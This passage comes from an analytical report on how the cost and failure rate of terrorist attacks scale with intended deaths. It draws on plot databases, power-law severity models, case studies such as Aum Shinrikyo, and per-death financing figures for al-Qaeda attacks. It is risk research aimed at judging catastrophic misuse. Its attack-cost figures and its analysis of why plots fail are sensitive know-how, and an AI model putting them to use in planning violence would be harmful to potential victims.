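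Schools are an unusual setting, since nearly two thirds of the would-be attackers were under 18 and most were current pupils, surrounded all day by people who knew them. Some of the foiled pairs might never have gone through with their attacks. But unlike the American Terrorism Study, this comparison holds the type of attack roughly constant, and a second person still appears to make failure much more likely.

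### Plots meant to kill

The American Terrorism Study counts a fire in an empty building as a success, but such a fire is little evidence about attacks that kill. In *The Mobilization Puzzle*, Jensen, Doody and colleagues (2023) sorted 1,433 extremist crimes in the United States from 1990 to 2021 by the harm the perpetrators intended. Their "mass casualty" category starts at four people killed or injured, far below this report's threshold of a hundred deaths. They also distinguished attacks that went ahead from attacks that achieved their immediate aim.

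| | Foiled beforehand | Failed through error or a change of mind | Went ahead | Achieved its aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property crimes | 14.4% | 9.1% | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| Plots to harm fewer than four people | 41.4% | 7.0% | 51.6% | 46.1% |
| Plots to harm four or more | 63.8% | 8.3% | 27.9% | 9.1% |

The share of plots that failed through the plotters' own actions hardly changes with ambition, but the share that somebody foiled rises from one in seven to almost two in three. Of the attacks that were meant to harm four or more people and went ahead, only about a third harmed that many.

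These rates give a rough measure of the cost per completed attack. Plotters who aim to harm fewer than four people need on average 2.2 attempts for each success, and those who aim to harm four or more need 11, about five times as many. If each attempt cost the same and the larger attack did ten times the damage, β would be about 0.7, which is sublinear. Cost would be superlinear in this example only if each attempt at the larger attack also cost more than twice as much.

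The gap may be overstated because Jensen and colleagues judged the aims of foiled plots partly from the plotters' own statements, and people talking to an undercover agent may boast. The comparison also covers a modest range of harm, so it can't show how the failure rate would change between an attack on ten people and one on a thousand.

### Deaths by lone attackers and by groups

Larger groups could make up for a higher failure rate by killing more people when they succeed. *Deadlier in the U.S.?* (Phillips, 2015) compared attacks in fifteen developed countries from 1970 to 2010. (This is Brian Phillips; a different Phillips wrote *The diseconomies of terrorism*.) Attacks by organisations were generally far more lethal than others, but in the United States lone attackers were usually deadlier. He attributed the exception to strong American counterterrorism, which makes organised attacks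 hard to carry out.

War on the Rocks reported older figures that fit the general pattern, with an average of 0.62 deaths per lone-wolf attack compared with 1.6 for all attacks in the countries studied. Lawfare's *Wolves Who Are Lonely* put the low toll down partly to one person having to do everything from planning to escape. Asal and Rethemeyer's *The Nature of the Beast* found that larger organisations were more lethal, as were those that controlled territory or had more connections to other groups. But an organisation with thousands of members can send a cell of three, so this is evidence about the resources behind a plot more than about the number of people in it.

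Turner, Chermak and Freilich, in *Attacks from lone terrorists in the US are more severe*, looked only at attacks that killed someone, 230 in all, to keep property crimes out of the comparison. For each death a lone attacker caused, people acting with others outside any clear group caused about 0.4, and members of informal or formal groups just over 0.6. Most of these differences were marginal. When they also counted injuries, it was much clearer that lone attackers did more harm.

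But Turner and colleagues controlled for the number of perpetrators and the type of weapon, two of the main reasons a group could do more damage. They also could not include group plots that police had stopped. Their result does not show that a lone attacker would become less dangerous by finding capable partners.

Attackers have increasingly worked alone. In Jensen and colleagues' data, lone offenders accounted for 38% of plots in the 1990s and 71% from 2011 to 2021. Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2024), in *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales*, found a similar trend among 143 people convicted of extremist offences between 1983 and 2021. Plotters may be responding to the risk of discovery, as Woo's model would predict, though the internet has also made it easier to become an extremist without joining a group. Even so, the overall share of American plots that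 went ahead fell from 54% in the 1990s to 39% in the most recent decade, as mass-casualty plots became more common and the police used more informants.

### Recruiting and existing ties

Jensen and colleagues also estimated how each of several factors affected whether violent plots went ahead, holding the others constant. Acting alone had no statistically significant effect. Trying to recruit others cut the odds of success by 82%, while each connection a perpetrator already had to another extremist raised them by 26%. Aiming to harm four or more people cut the odds by 69%, and choosing a difficult type of attack cut them by 82%.

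This analysis tests Woo's model imperfectly. It controls for whether an informant was present and whether a bystander reported the plot, which are the ways extra members are supposed to expose a plot. It also uses 1,532 records for 958 violent plots, probably because each perpetrator has a separate record, so plots with many members count several times. The contrast between recruits and existing contacts is still plausible, since strangers are riskier to involve than old friends.

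On this evidence, the number of steps in a plot and the time they take predict failure better than the number of people. Including plots that were already being watched inflates the effect of steps, but probably doesn't account for all of it, since more ambitious and more difficult plots also fail more often in Jensen and colleagues' separate data. Extra people do seem to add risk when a plotter has to look for them, and in the one setting that compares pairs with individuals directly. None of these studies tests the steepest part of Woo's table, because their largest category is four or more participants. His figures for cells of seven to ten depend on extrapolation.

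## What do the sizes of past attacks imply about the cost of scale?

Plot records contain too few attempts to kill hundreds of people to show how cost changes with damage at that scale. Lists of completed attacks cover a wider range, from single murders to September 2001. If cost rises faster than damage, large attacks should be scarce, so the rate at which attacks become less frequent as they get larger seems to offer indirect evidence about cost. That rate is remarkably regular, but at least two quite different mechanisms could produce it.

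### How a power law works

The sizes of attacks vary far more than quantities that cluster around an average, such as adult height. No adult is ten times taller than average. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analysed worldwide data in which the deadliest attack killed 2,749 people, more than 600 times the average of 4.35 for deadly attacks.

A power law describes quantities of this kind. The probability p(x) that an attack kills x people is

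p(x) = C·x^(−α)

where C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one and α is the tail exponent. With α = 2, doubling the size divides the frequency by 2², or four. Attacks that kill twenty people are then a quarter as common as attacks that kill ten, and attacks that kill 2,000 are a quarter as common as attacks that kill 1,000. The ratio is the same at every size, so a power law has no point at which attacks become a separate, exceptional kind. To show how far this departs from everyday experience, Clauset and colleagues imagined a United States where heights followed a power law with roughly the real average. Nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

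The frequency of attacks that kill *at least* x people falls as x^(−(α−1)). The exponent is one lower than α because this frequency adds up all the larger sizes. Attacks at least ten times as large are therefore 10^(α−1) times rarer, but each kills ten times as many people, so total deaths change by a factor of 10 ÷ 10^(α−1) = 10^(2−α) with every tenfold step up in size. If α is above 2, each step adds fewer deaths than the last. If it is exactly 2, every step adds the same number, and if it is below 2, each step adds more than the one before and the few largest attacks dominate the total.

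### The exponents in the record

Clauset and colleagues used a database of more than 28,000 attacks between 1968 and June 2006, compiled by the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism. They kept the 10,878 that killed or injured someone. Each entry covers one target in one city on one day, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 appear as three entries, and the 2,749 deaths cover only New York.

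Real data seldom follow a power law all the way down to the smallest sizes. Clauset and colleagues therefore tried a range of lower cut-offs, estimated α above each one, and kept the cut-off where the curve fit the data best. For deaths, the best cut-off was twelve, which left 547 attacks and gave an α of 2.38. They repeated this for subsets of attacks, counting casualties (deaths plus injuries) instead of deaths. The last two columns of the table are calculated from α using the formulas above.

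| | Attacks above the cut-off | α (standard error) | Attacks ten times as large are rarer by a factor of | Harm in each tenfold step, relative to the step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, worldwide | 547 | 2.38 (0.06) | 24 | 0.42 |
| Casualties, non-OECD countries | 438 | 2.51 (0.07) | 32 | 0.31 |
| Casualties, OECD countries | 158 | 2.02 (0.09) | 10 | 0.95 |
| Casualties, explosives | 412 | 2.52 (0.07) | 33 | 0.30 |
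| Casualties, firearms | 744 | 2.37 (0.05) | 23 | 0.43 |
| Casualties, fire | 85 | 1.9 (0.1) | 8 | 1.3 |
| Casualties, chemical or biological | 19 | 1.5 (0.2) | 3 | 3.2 |

With an exponent of 2.38, attacks that kill between 12 and 120 people account for about 58% of deaths from attacks above the cut-off, and larger attacks account for the other 42%.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had thirty members when Clauset and colleagues wrote. The exponent for attacks in those countries is 2.02, which is indistinguishable from 2, so attacks that hurt a thousand people have together done about as much harm there as attacks that hurt a hundred. Eight of the thirty members suffered 84% of the attacks, and Turkey alone suffered more than a quarter, so the exponent only loosely describes rich countries in general.

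If the exponent for chemical and biological attacks is 1.5, the largest attacks do nearly all the harm, and the average toll keeps rising as the record gets longer. But that estimate uses only nineteen attacks, and Clauset and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded toll of the largest, 5,012 casualties in the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, is too high. An earlier version of the analysis, Clauset and Young's *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, gave 1.8 for the same category. The exponent may be below 2, but these data aren't enough to show that.

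### A model in which plots take time

Standard models of terrorism predict the size of attacks poorly. Clauset and colleagues adapted one that predicts the number of attacks in a country from its politics and economy, so that it predicted deaths per attack instead. Its largest prediction was fewer than ten deaths. They then proposed a model in which a plot becomes potentially more destructive the longer its planners work on it, but each extra day is another chance for the police to stop it or the planners to give up.

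Suppose that potential severity grows exponentially with planning time t, at rate μ, and that plots drop out at a constant rate ν. Measuring severity x in units of the smallest attack,

x = e^(μt)

share of plots surviving to time t = e^(−νt)

An attack of size x needs a planning time of t = ln(x)/μ. Putting this into the second formula gives the share of plots that survive long enough to reach size x:

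e^(−ν·ln(x)/μ) = x^(−ν/μ)

If people set out on plots of every length equally often, the number of completed attacks of at least size x falls in the same way. That is a power law, and matching its exponent to α − 1 gives

α = 1 + ν/μ

If a plot's potential severity doubles in the time it takes half of all plots to drop out, the dropout rate ν equals the growth rate μ, and α is 2. The observed α of 2.38 means that plots drop out 1.38 times as fast as their potential severity grows. Better policing raises ν and makes large attacks rarer. Anything that helps planners work faster raises μ, and a 38% rise would bring α down to 2 if ν stayed the same.

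Clauset and colleagues go no further than the exponent, but their model also has an implication for cost, which is inferred here and which they do not draw. If a share x^(−ν/μ) of plots survives, each completed attack of size x takes x^(ν/μ) attempts. The number of attempts therefore rises with damage to the power α − 1, which is greater than 1 exactly when α is greater than 2. For α = 2.38, an attack ten times as large takes 24 times as many attempts per success, and one a hundred times as large takes about 575 times as many. In the formula C = D^β, β would be 1.38, so cost would rise faster than damage. Each attempt at a larger attack also takes longer, but planning time grows only with the logarithm of size, so this makes cost rise only slightly faster.

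The 2007 paper uses κ and λ instead of μ and ν. It writes α = 1 − κ/λ, with κ positive and λ negative, and describes κ as the rate at which planning increases severity. Taken literally, this would mean that faster growth in severity makes large attacks rarer, which is backwards. Clauset and Young's first version uses the same signs. The 2007 paper also suggests that states have a slight advantage over terrorists, which makes κ larger than λ in absolute value. That remark makes sense only if κ describes the state's side, so the descriptions of κ and λ appear to have been swapped. The formula gives a sensible result once they are switched back.

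Clauset and colleagues illustrate the model by contrasting the 2001 attacks, in preparation from about 1996, with the failed attempt on London's transport system on 21 July 2005, apparently a hurried copy of the bombings two weeks earlier. Two cases prove little, and the model fits Kaplan's jihadist plots less well. Those plots had an arrest risk of about 0.3% per day. If arrest were the only way for a plot to end, an α of 2.38 would require severity to grow by about 0.2% per day, or tenfold in three years. Nearly all of the plots lasted less than 750 days, enough for severity to grow only fivefold, but an attack that kills 2,749 people is more than two hundred times as deadly as one that kills twelve. If plotters also gave up so often that 1% of plots ended each day, severity would grow tenfold in about ten months, which fits the record better. So either many plots were abandoned without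 being recorded, or something besides planning time determines how deadly an attack is.

The OECD figures also fit poorly with the idea that policing makes large attacks rare. If it does, α should be highest in the countries with the most effective police, which are also the only ones where Woo thinks his interdiction model applies. Clauset and colleagues found that α was lower inside the OECD (2.02) than outside it (2.51). Perhaps police in rich countries stop small attacks as efficiently as large ones, or perhaps attackers save their most ambitious plans for rich countries. Clauset and colleagues suggest that industrial technology may make more severe attacks possible, but they think political reasons must matter as well, because the attacks are so concentrated in a few member countries.

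### Groups that merge and break up

A rival explanation does not assume a rising cost. *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism*, by Johnson, Spagat and colleagues, models an insurgent force as groups that keep merging and splitting. Every group is equally likely to be involved in an attack in any given period, and the typical toll of its attacks is proportional to its strength. In the model, group strengths, and therefore tolls, settle into a power law with α = 2.5. Johnson and colleagues found exponents close to 2.5 in the wars in Iraq, Colombia and Afghanistan, and noted that Clauset and Young had found the same value for terrorism outside the G7 group of large, rich democracies.

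Clauset and Wiegel (2009) worked out why in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*. They assume a large, constant pool of people inclined to terrorism. Two cells merge with a probability proportional to the product of their sizes, because that product is the number of possible acquaintances between their members. Occasionally a cell breaks up into individuals. In the steady state, for every 1,000 people on their own there are about 125 pairs, 42 cells of three, 20 of four and 11 of five, and for larger cells the numbers fall as size to the power −2.5. This exponent does not depend on how often cells of each size break up, as long as the pool is large. In this model, police pressure that breaks up cells more often leaves α unchanged, whereas in the planning model it raises α.

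The implications for cost also differ sharply. A cell of a hundred people kills ten times as many as a cell of ten, so the number of attackers needed rises in exact proportion to deaths. Yet attacks ten times as large are 32 times rarer, only because few large cells exist at any moment. Applied to the same exponent of 2.5, the planning model would give a β of 1.5.

Later work has widened the range of exponents that the merging model has to explain. *David Versus Goliath* (Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel, 2017) fitted a separate power law to each of 202 armed conflicts in Africa and Asia and 57 terrorist organisations. The exponents cluster around 2.5, but 95% of those for the conflicts lie between 1.5 and 4.1. Under the planning model, β would range from 0.5 (strongly sublinear) to 3.1 (extremely superlinear).

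Spagat and colleagues also used a random third of the conflicts to predict the mix of event sizes in the rest. Power laws gave narrower and about equally accurate predictions compared with the log-normal distribution, a common alternative whose tail eventually falls faster. The comparison covered the ratio of events with at least ten deaths to events with at least fifteen, sizes for which data are plentiful. Predictions were weaker for the largest events.

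*Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (Huo, Manrique and colleagues, 2024) applies the model to Gaza and the West Bank. In the model, α is 2.5 if fighters can form ties at any distance and 2.0 if they can form them only with people nearby. The measured α fell from 2.6 to 2.0 after the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Events ten times as large had been about 40 times rarer and became only ten times rarer. Huo and colleagues attribute the change to fighting in a confined area where long-range communication had become dangerous for fighters. But casualties in their model can come from either side, so a shift towards heavy bombardment by an army could also have lowered α.

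In *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, Abdou and Johnson (2026) estimated exponents for both countries from January 2023 to the summer of 2025, mostly between 2.5 and 3.5. Their version of the model permits exponents from 1.5 to 3.5, depending on how robust large clusters of fighters are. Because that range is so wide, data that fall inside it give the model little support, and Abdou and Johnson say they did not test whether other distributions fit better. They also saw α drop temporarily before some of the largest battles and cautiously suggest that such a drop could serve as an early warning.

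### Do bigger organisations carry out bigger attacks?

If deadlier attacks required many more people or much more money, large organisations should be able to carry out deadlier attacks than small ones. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012) tested this in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, using 10,335 attacks by 910 organisations between 1968 and 2008. They found that organisations attack more often as they gain experience, with the delay between attacks shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to the number already carried out. The severity of attacks does not change with experience, and a group's first deadly attack is about as lethal, on average, as those of highly experienced groups.

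Clauset and Gleditsch also had expert estimates of membership for 80 groups, to the nearest order of magnitude. Larger groups had shorter gaps between attacks, but after allowing for this and for the number of attacks, they found no significant relationship between a group's size and the death toll of its deadliest attack. A second analysis, of 167 groups, did find a modest link between severity and experience, though experience explained little of the variation in severity. Clauset and Gleditsch conclude that large organisations kill more people because they attack more often, which would explain why *The Nature of the Beast* found them more lethal.

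This result is hard to reconcile with a large fixed cost that only big organisations can pay. Clauset and Gleditsch point out that it also counts against the merging model, which makes an attack's severity proportional to the size of the group behind it. But the merging model is about cells, and large organisations also use small cells, which weakens the objection. Clauset and Gleditsch consider the planning model still viable because it makes no assumption about group size. They also leave open an explanation in which population density varies enormously from place to place and attackers prefer dense places. Clauset and colleagues had earlier tested a cruder version of this idea and found only a weak correlation, about 0.2, between an attack's death toll and the population of the city where it happened.

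Clauset and Gleditsch inferred that terrorism cannot be mass-produced, because people have to plan each attack around a particular target. Having more recruits lets a group run more plots at once but does not make any one of them larger. Clauset and Gleditsch expected this limit to hold even for cyber-terrorism without advances in "general artificial intelligence".

### The chance of another attack like September 2001

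A power law can be used to estimate the probability of an event that has happened only once. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 to estimate how likely the record was to include at least one attack as deadly as the 2001 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people. The paper left that attack out of the data before fitting the curve. The deadliest remaining attack, at Sinjar in Iraq in August 2007, killed about 500 people.

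About 994 attacks killed ten or more people. With α = 2.4, the share of these that would kill at least 2,749 is (10/2,749)^1.4, or about one in 2,600. The expected number of attacks that large is then 0.38, so a rough estimate of the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%. Clauset and Woodard refined this by resampling the data 10,000 times and refitting the curve each time, which gave 30%. When they also let the ten-death cut-off vary, they got 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%.

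The estimated probability of an attack as large as the one in 2001 depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. Clauset and colleagues had rejected the log-normal in 2007, but Clauset and Woodard could not rule out either the log-normal or the stretched exponential when they compared only attacks with at least ten deaths. The log-normal gave a probability of 11% and the stretched exponential 19%, so the published range is 11% to 35%. Clauset and Woodard considered these probabilities high enough to conclude that the size of the 2001 attack was not a statistical outlier.

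They then forecast the chance of at least one such attack between 2012 and 2021 under three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks per year.

| Deadly attacks per year | Log-normal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 (the level of 2007) | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% |

The journal printed six comments with the article, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. In one of them, Mohler (2013) noted that most of the spread from 4% to 94% comes from uncertainty about how many attacks there will be. His own model, fitted to attacks since 1980 that killed ten or more people, predicted 1,000 to 3,000 such attacks over the decade, close to the middle scenario. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the article's method on simulated data for which the true probability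 was known. The 90% intervals contained that probability about 90% of the time in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two.

The criticisms of the tail's shape matter more for cost. Mohler noticed that the fitted curve for explosives runs above the data for the largest few dozen attacks. When he fitted a separate slope to the 43 deadliest, the estimated chance of a 2001-sized attack with explosives dropped from 37% to about 4%, though he conceded that 43 attacks may be too small a sample. He also calculated that, with α = 2.4, the record had a 5% chance of including an attack with more than about 12,000 deaths, and asked whether knives or guns could ever kill that many.

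Schoenberg (2013) proposed a tapered distribution, used in the study of earthquakes, which follows a power law up to some size and then falls much faster. Under this distribution, the 2001 attack might be an outlier after all. In the planning model, a taper would mean that β is higher for very large attacks than for moderate ones, so cost would rise most steeply in the range that matters for catastrophic misuse. The record has too few attacks of that size to tell whether the taper exists.

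Other commentators doubted that forty years of terrorism form a single process. Gill (2013) pointed to the decline of home-grown groups in Western Europe and the rise of attacks in Eastern Europe and India. As a caution, White (2013) noted that three of the ten American presidents between 1865 and 1901 were assassinated. A forecaster in 1902 would therefore have expected about five more such killings in the twentieth century, but there was only one. In their *Rejoinder* (2014), Clauset and Woodard called the smoothness of the global distribution a puzzle, given how much each attack depends on circumstances, and took it as a sign that some aspects of terrorism are more predictable than people assume.

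No attack between 2012 and 2021 killed as many as 2,749 people. The closest was in June 2014, when Islamic State massacred between 1,100 and 1,700 unarmed Iraqi cadets and soldiers near Camp Speicher. Under the middle scenario, the probability of a decade without a 2001-sized attack was 54% with the power law and 81% with the log-normal, so the outcome favours the log-normal by only 1.5 to 1. A lower threshold gives a slightly better test. Under the same scenario, the power law with α = 2.4 predicts about 2.6 attacks that killed at least a thousand people during the decade. Camp Speicher is the clearest case, and if the power law is right, there would still be one or none about a quarter of the time.

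The 7 October attack killed about 1,200 people in Israel, two years after the forecast period ended. It also illustrates Schoenberg's complaint that the boundary between one event and the next is often subjective. Hamas and its allies attacked many places that day, so the rule of one target in one city would split the attack into many smaller entries. The same problem applies to Islamic State's killing of several thousand Yazidis around Sinjar in August 2014, which took place over many days and in many villages. If those killings were counted as one attack, the forecast would probably have come true.

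### Why frequency alone cannot reveal cost

The number of completed attacks of a given size depends both on what each one costs and on how much effort attackers put into attacks of that size. Suppose that the cost per completed attack rises as x^β, and that the total effort devoted to each tenfold range of sizes falls as x^(−γ). The number of completed attacks is effort divided by cost, so it falls as x^(−(β+γ)), and

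α − 1 = β + γ

The record supplies α, but β and γ can be traded off against each other. For α = 2.38:

| Total effort on attacks ten times as large | γ | Implied β | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | −0.30 | 1.68 | Superlinear |
| The same | 0 | 1.38 | Superlinear |
| 2.4 times less | 0.38 | 1.00 | Linear |
| 5 times less | 0.70 | 0.68 | Sublinear |

The planning model corresponds to the equal-effort row, because it assumes that people start plots of every length equally often. The merging model has a β of 1 and a γ of 0.5, because the cells in each tenfold range contain about a third as many people in total as those in the range below. The evidence for superlinear cost disappears if attackers are a little less interested in very large attacks than in smaller ones, or a little less able to assemble for them.

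More data of the same kind would not help show how the cost of an attack changes with its size. Gill notes that the databases consist mostly of attacks that took place, and omit those that attackers cancelled or that governments prevented and kept quiet. A size range with few completed attacks may have had few attempts or many failures. Clauset and Woodard accept that their probabilities already include the effect of past prevention.

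Attackers may also have little control over how many people die, because the toll partly depends on crowds, the speed of medical help and luck. When many independent factors multiply together, the result tends towards a log-normal distribution, one of the shapes that Clauset and Woodard could not rule out. Two groups could then spend the same amount on the same plan and kill three people in one case and three hundred in the other. Some large attacks would be ordinary attacks that happened to kill far more people than usual, and we could not infer the cost of planning a large attack from how rare such outcomes are.

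Finally, α depends on which attacks the database includes. In Clauset and colleagues' two-year windows, it stayed near 2 until 1998, when the database began to include many more domestic attacks, and then rose to about 2.5. For international attacks alone, Clauset and Woodard estimated it at 1.93. Under the equal-effort assumption, the same database therefore implies a β of about 1.5 with domestic attacks and 0.93 without them. Estimating β independently of this choice would require a count of attempts at each size, including abandoned ones.

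## Are large attacks rare because they are hard or because few attackers want them?

The record of past attacks doesn't show whether large attacks are rare because they are hard or because few attackers want them, but the two explanations make different predictions about what happens when tools improve. Suppose a thousand groups each want to kill a thousand people but only one is able to, or all of them are able to but only one wants to. Either way, there is one very large attack. If better tools make ten times as many groups capable, there will be ten attacks in the first case and still one in the second.

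People seldom make serious plans for something they think is impossible, so attackers may seem uninterested in killing thousands partly because it is hard. If so, better tools would eventually lead to more attacks, even if few attackers want large ones now. We can learn about desire from what attackers do when larger attacks are within their reach, and about difficulty from what happens to groups that clearly want mass death.

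### The case for motive

In 1975 Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, wrote that terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. Violence got them attention and bargaining power, but too much of it would drive away supporters and provoke governments. On this view, a group has a preferred death toll and would not exceed it even if killing more people took no extra money or effort. In the 2000s Jenkins revised the remark, writing that many terrorists now wanted both many people watching and many dead.

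Even al-Qaeda, one of the main reasons for the revision, had aims that killing could only partly serve. The UN Security Council's *First report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2004) describes its main objective as political and social change in the Muslim world. Attacks on Western targets were meant to make Western countries withdraw, which would weaken governments that al-Qaeda wanted to overthrow. The report adds that groups inspired by al-Qaeda had created an international sense of crisis with minimal resources and worldwide publicity. A group with such aims may want to kill thousands of people, but it is hard to see what it would gain by killing millions.

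Stated aims can mislead, and in the essay *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, Gwern Branwen infers terrorist groups' aims from their behaviour instead. These groups often have money, members and years to prepare, yet most of their attacks kill few people or nobody. Individuals with no organisation and little preparation have killed dozens of people in a day. In 2011 one man killed 77 people in Norway, more than almost any organised attack has killed in the rich countries. If killing were their main aim, terrorist groups would have copied these simple methods long ago. Stupidity or fanaticism might explain why one group has failed to do so, but hardly why nearly all of them have failed for generations. Gwern concludes that killing is not their main aim.

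It is less clear what does matter to terrorists. They may prefer spectacular attacks because these make better propaganda, even if they kill fewer people for the effort, a possibility Gwern takes from Philip Bobbitt's book *Terror and Consent*. Gwern doubts this, because attacks need not be spectacular to frighten people. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, or 0.17% of the death toll of 11 September, and Gwern recalls that they at least doubled the fear in the United States. If terrorists mainly wanted to cause fear, a steady series of small attacks would work well.

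Gwern prefers the explanation that people join terrorist groups largely for the company. Elaborate plans are more fun to discuss with friends than simple ones, and few members would accept years of solitary, boring discipline to kill more people. Gwern adds that very few people, terrorists included, care about any goal enough to give up everything else for it.

### How far the argument reaches

Gwern takes the solitary killers from a list ranked by number of victims, and so compares the deadliest individuals on record with ordinary terrorist attacks. Lone attackers kill fewer than one person on average. The list makes simple methods look easier than they are because it leaves out people who tried them and killed nobody.

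The argument also covers a limited range of sizes. Most of the attacks Gwern cites killed about 10 to 90 people, and the highest toll attributed to one person is 108, in a Chinese case from 2001 that Gwern seems to regard as disputed. If killing fifty people is easy and terrorists rarely do it, lack of desire probably explains part of the shortage of attacks of that size. It doesn't follow that killing three thousand people is easy. The difficulty could be nearly flat up to a hundred deaths and rise steeply beyond that. Gwern would then be right about ordinary terrorism, but difficulty would still explain why attacks the size of those in September 2001 are so rare.

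Terrorists' incompetence is also ambiguous evidence. Gwern describes most terrorists as impulsive, inconsistent and poorly prepared, and treats this as a sign that they don't care much about results. But people who are willing to murder strangers may simply be less capable than average, or may have trouble recruiting anyone capable. Competence would then be the scarce resource. It counts as a cost, and better tools could supply some of it.

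Records of plots support the same conclusion. In Jensen and colleagues' data, most American plots to harm four or more people failed, so many people have tried to cause more harm than they managed to. We can infer little from these data about how many people would like to kill a thousand.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known group that wanted mass death and had the means to pursue it. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that the cult must bring about an apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. Aum turned to violence after its candidates won no seats in Japan's 1990 parliamentary election. It had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, and it recruited scientists from among Japan's best-educated young people. Over about five years it tried to acquire chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

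Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands, and its earlier attack in the city of Matsumoto killed eight. A commonly repeated estimate puts the cost of Aum's chemical programme at about $30 million, or $1.4 million for each of these 21 deaths. The attacks of September 2001 cost al-Qaeda less than $170 per death, so by this estimate Aum spent more than 8,000 times as much per death.

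Aum's failure to build a reliable weapon seems to have come mostly from the difficulty of the work, since the cult had the desire, scientists, money and time. Woo's model of leaks doesn't explain the failure well, because the Japanese police were slow to investigate a registered religious organisation and Aum was able to work for years on a scale that should have guaranteed its discovery. The police did eventually close in, though, and the cult attacked the subway in a hurry to forestall a raid.

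A group that wanted to kill millions had no ordinary method that could do it, so it had to give up the aim or attempt something very hard. A defender of the motive argument could reply that Aum would have killed more people with ordinary weapons and chose exotic ones for their own sake. Aum's search for a machine to cause earthquakes gives this some support, but the reply is about Aum's choice of method rather than how hard it is to kill millions.

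Other ambitious groups did no better with unconventional weapons. Before September 2001, Osama bin Laden met a Pakistani nuclear scientist who shared his views, and two months after the attacks he told a journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons. The claim was almost certainly false, and no such attack followed. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off a series of crude chemical bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the explosions caused the deaths. Its successor, Islamic State, had about 30,000 fighters and at one point taxed a population larger than New York City's. It used chemical weapons dozens of times, but these were also weak.

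These cases all involve one family of weapons. They show that this route to mass death has a high fixed cost and a high failure rate, but they are weaker evidence of how cost rises with damage along other routes. They also predate the AI systems of the past few years, which might supply some of the expertise these groups lacked.

### Violent groups that did manage difficult engineering

Some criminal and armed groups have succeeded at technically demanding projects while in hiding. In 2016 the *Journal of Strategic Security* published *Designing Danger* (2016), a special issue of case studies by researchers at START. Besides Aum, it covers the submarines of the Colombian rebel group FARC, the private radio network of the Mexican drug cartel Los Zetas, the tunnels that Hamas dug into Israel, and the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. Ackerman (2016), in *Comparative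 Analysis of VNSA Complex Engineering Efforts*, concludes that at least some violent groups are capable of "genuinely impressive feats of engineering", though success is far from guaranteed. (VNSA stands for violent non-state actor.)

Rivinius (2016), in START's announcement of the issue, also titled *Designing Danger*, lists five traits that seem to favour such projects. The group takes risks, can commit large resources for a long time, has a specialised unit working somewhere fairly safe, persists after setbacks, and has the necessary expertise or can easily get it. These are hypotheses from a handful of cases. Aum appears to have had all five, so they can't be sufficient to produce a weapon that kills on a large scale.

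Unlike Aum's weapons, FARC's submarines, the Zetas' radios and Hamas's tunnels could be used repeatedly, so the groups could spread the fixed cost over many uses and correct mistakes as they went. Even a crude first submarine is useful if it makes one delivery. A weapon meant to kill thousands may be used only once, and every trial gives the authorities another chance to notice. FARC, the Zetas and Hamas also controlled territory or had places where the police rarely interfered. Their success shows that expertise and secrecy can coexist, so it is risky to rely on violent groups being incompetent. But that success probably overstates such groups' chances with a mass-casualty weapon.

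The cases are also evidence about motive. According to Rivinius, groups are most likely to attempt complex engineering when their existing technology cannot handle a change in their circumstances and they cannot get what they need from outside. A group that gets the publicity it wants from a simple attack does not have this reason to try something harder, so the ease of small attacks may reduce the number of attempts at very large ones.

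### What large attacks cost in money

If large attacks were hard mainly because they are expensive, their cost should rise steeply with the number of deaths. The best figures for al-Qaeda's operations come from *Monograph on Terrorist Financing* (Roth, Greenburg and Wille, 2004). Staff of the 9/11 Commission, the US government's inquiry into the September 2001 attacks, wrote it with access to classified intelligence and law enforcement files. A team that monitored UN sanctions on al-Qaeda published its own figures the same year. *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015) estimated costs for 40 cells from court documents and press reports.

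Estimates of what an attack cost often differ. The 9/11 Commission monograph's chapter *Al Qaeda's Means and Methods to Raise, Move, and Use Money* gives about $10,000 for the bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and about $20,000 for the Bali nightclub bombings. The UN team put both at under $50,000, according to the Taipei Times (2004). The team put the Madrid train bombings at $10,000, the Sun Journal reported, whereas Oftedal puts them above $20,000. Estimates for the London bombings are closer, at about $14,000 in IEMed's *La financiacion del terrorismo* (2020) and $15,000 from the Washington Institute.

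| Attack | Deaths | Estimated cost in money | Cost per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, 1998 | 231 | $10,000 to under $50,000 | $43 to under $220 |
| United States, 11 September 2001 | nearly 3,000 | $400,000 to $500,000 | $130 to $170 |
| Bali, 2002 | 202 | $20,000 to under $50,000 | $100 to under $250 |
| Istanbul, 2003 | 62 | under $40,000 | under $650 |
| Madrid, 2004 | 191 | $10,000 to over $20,000 | $50 to over $100 |
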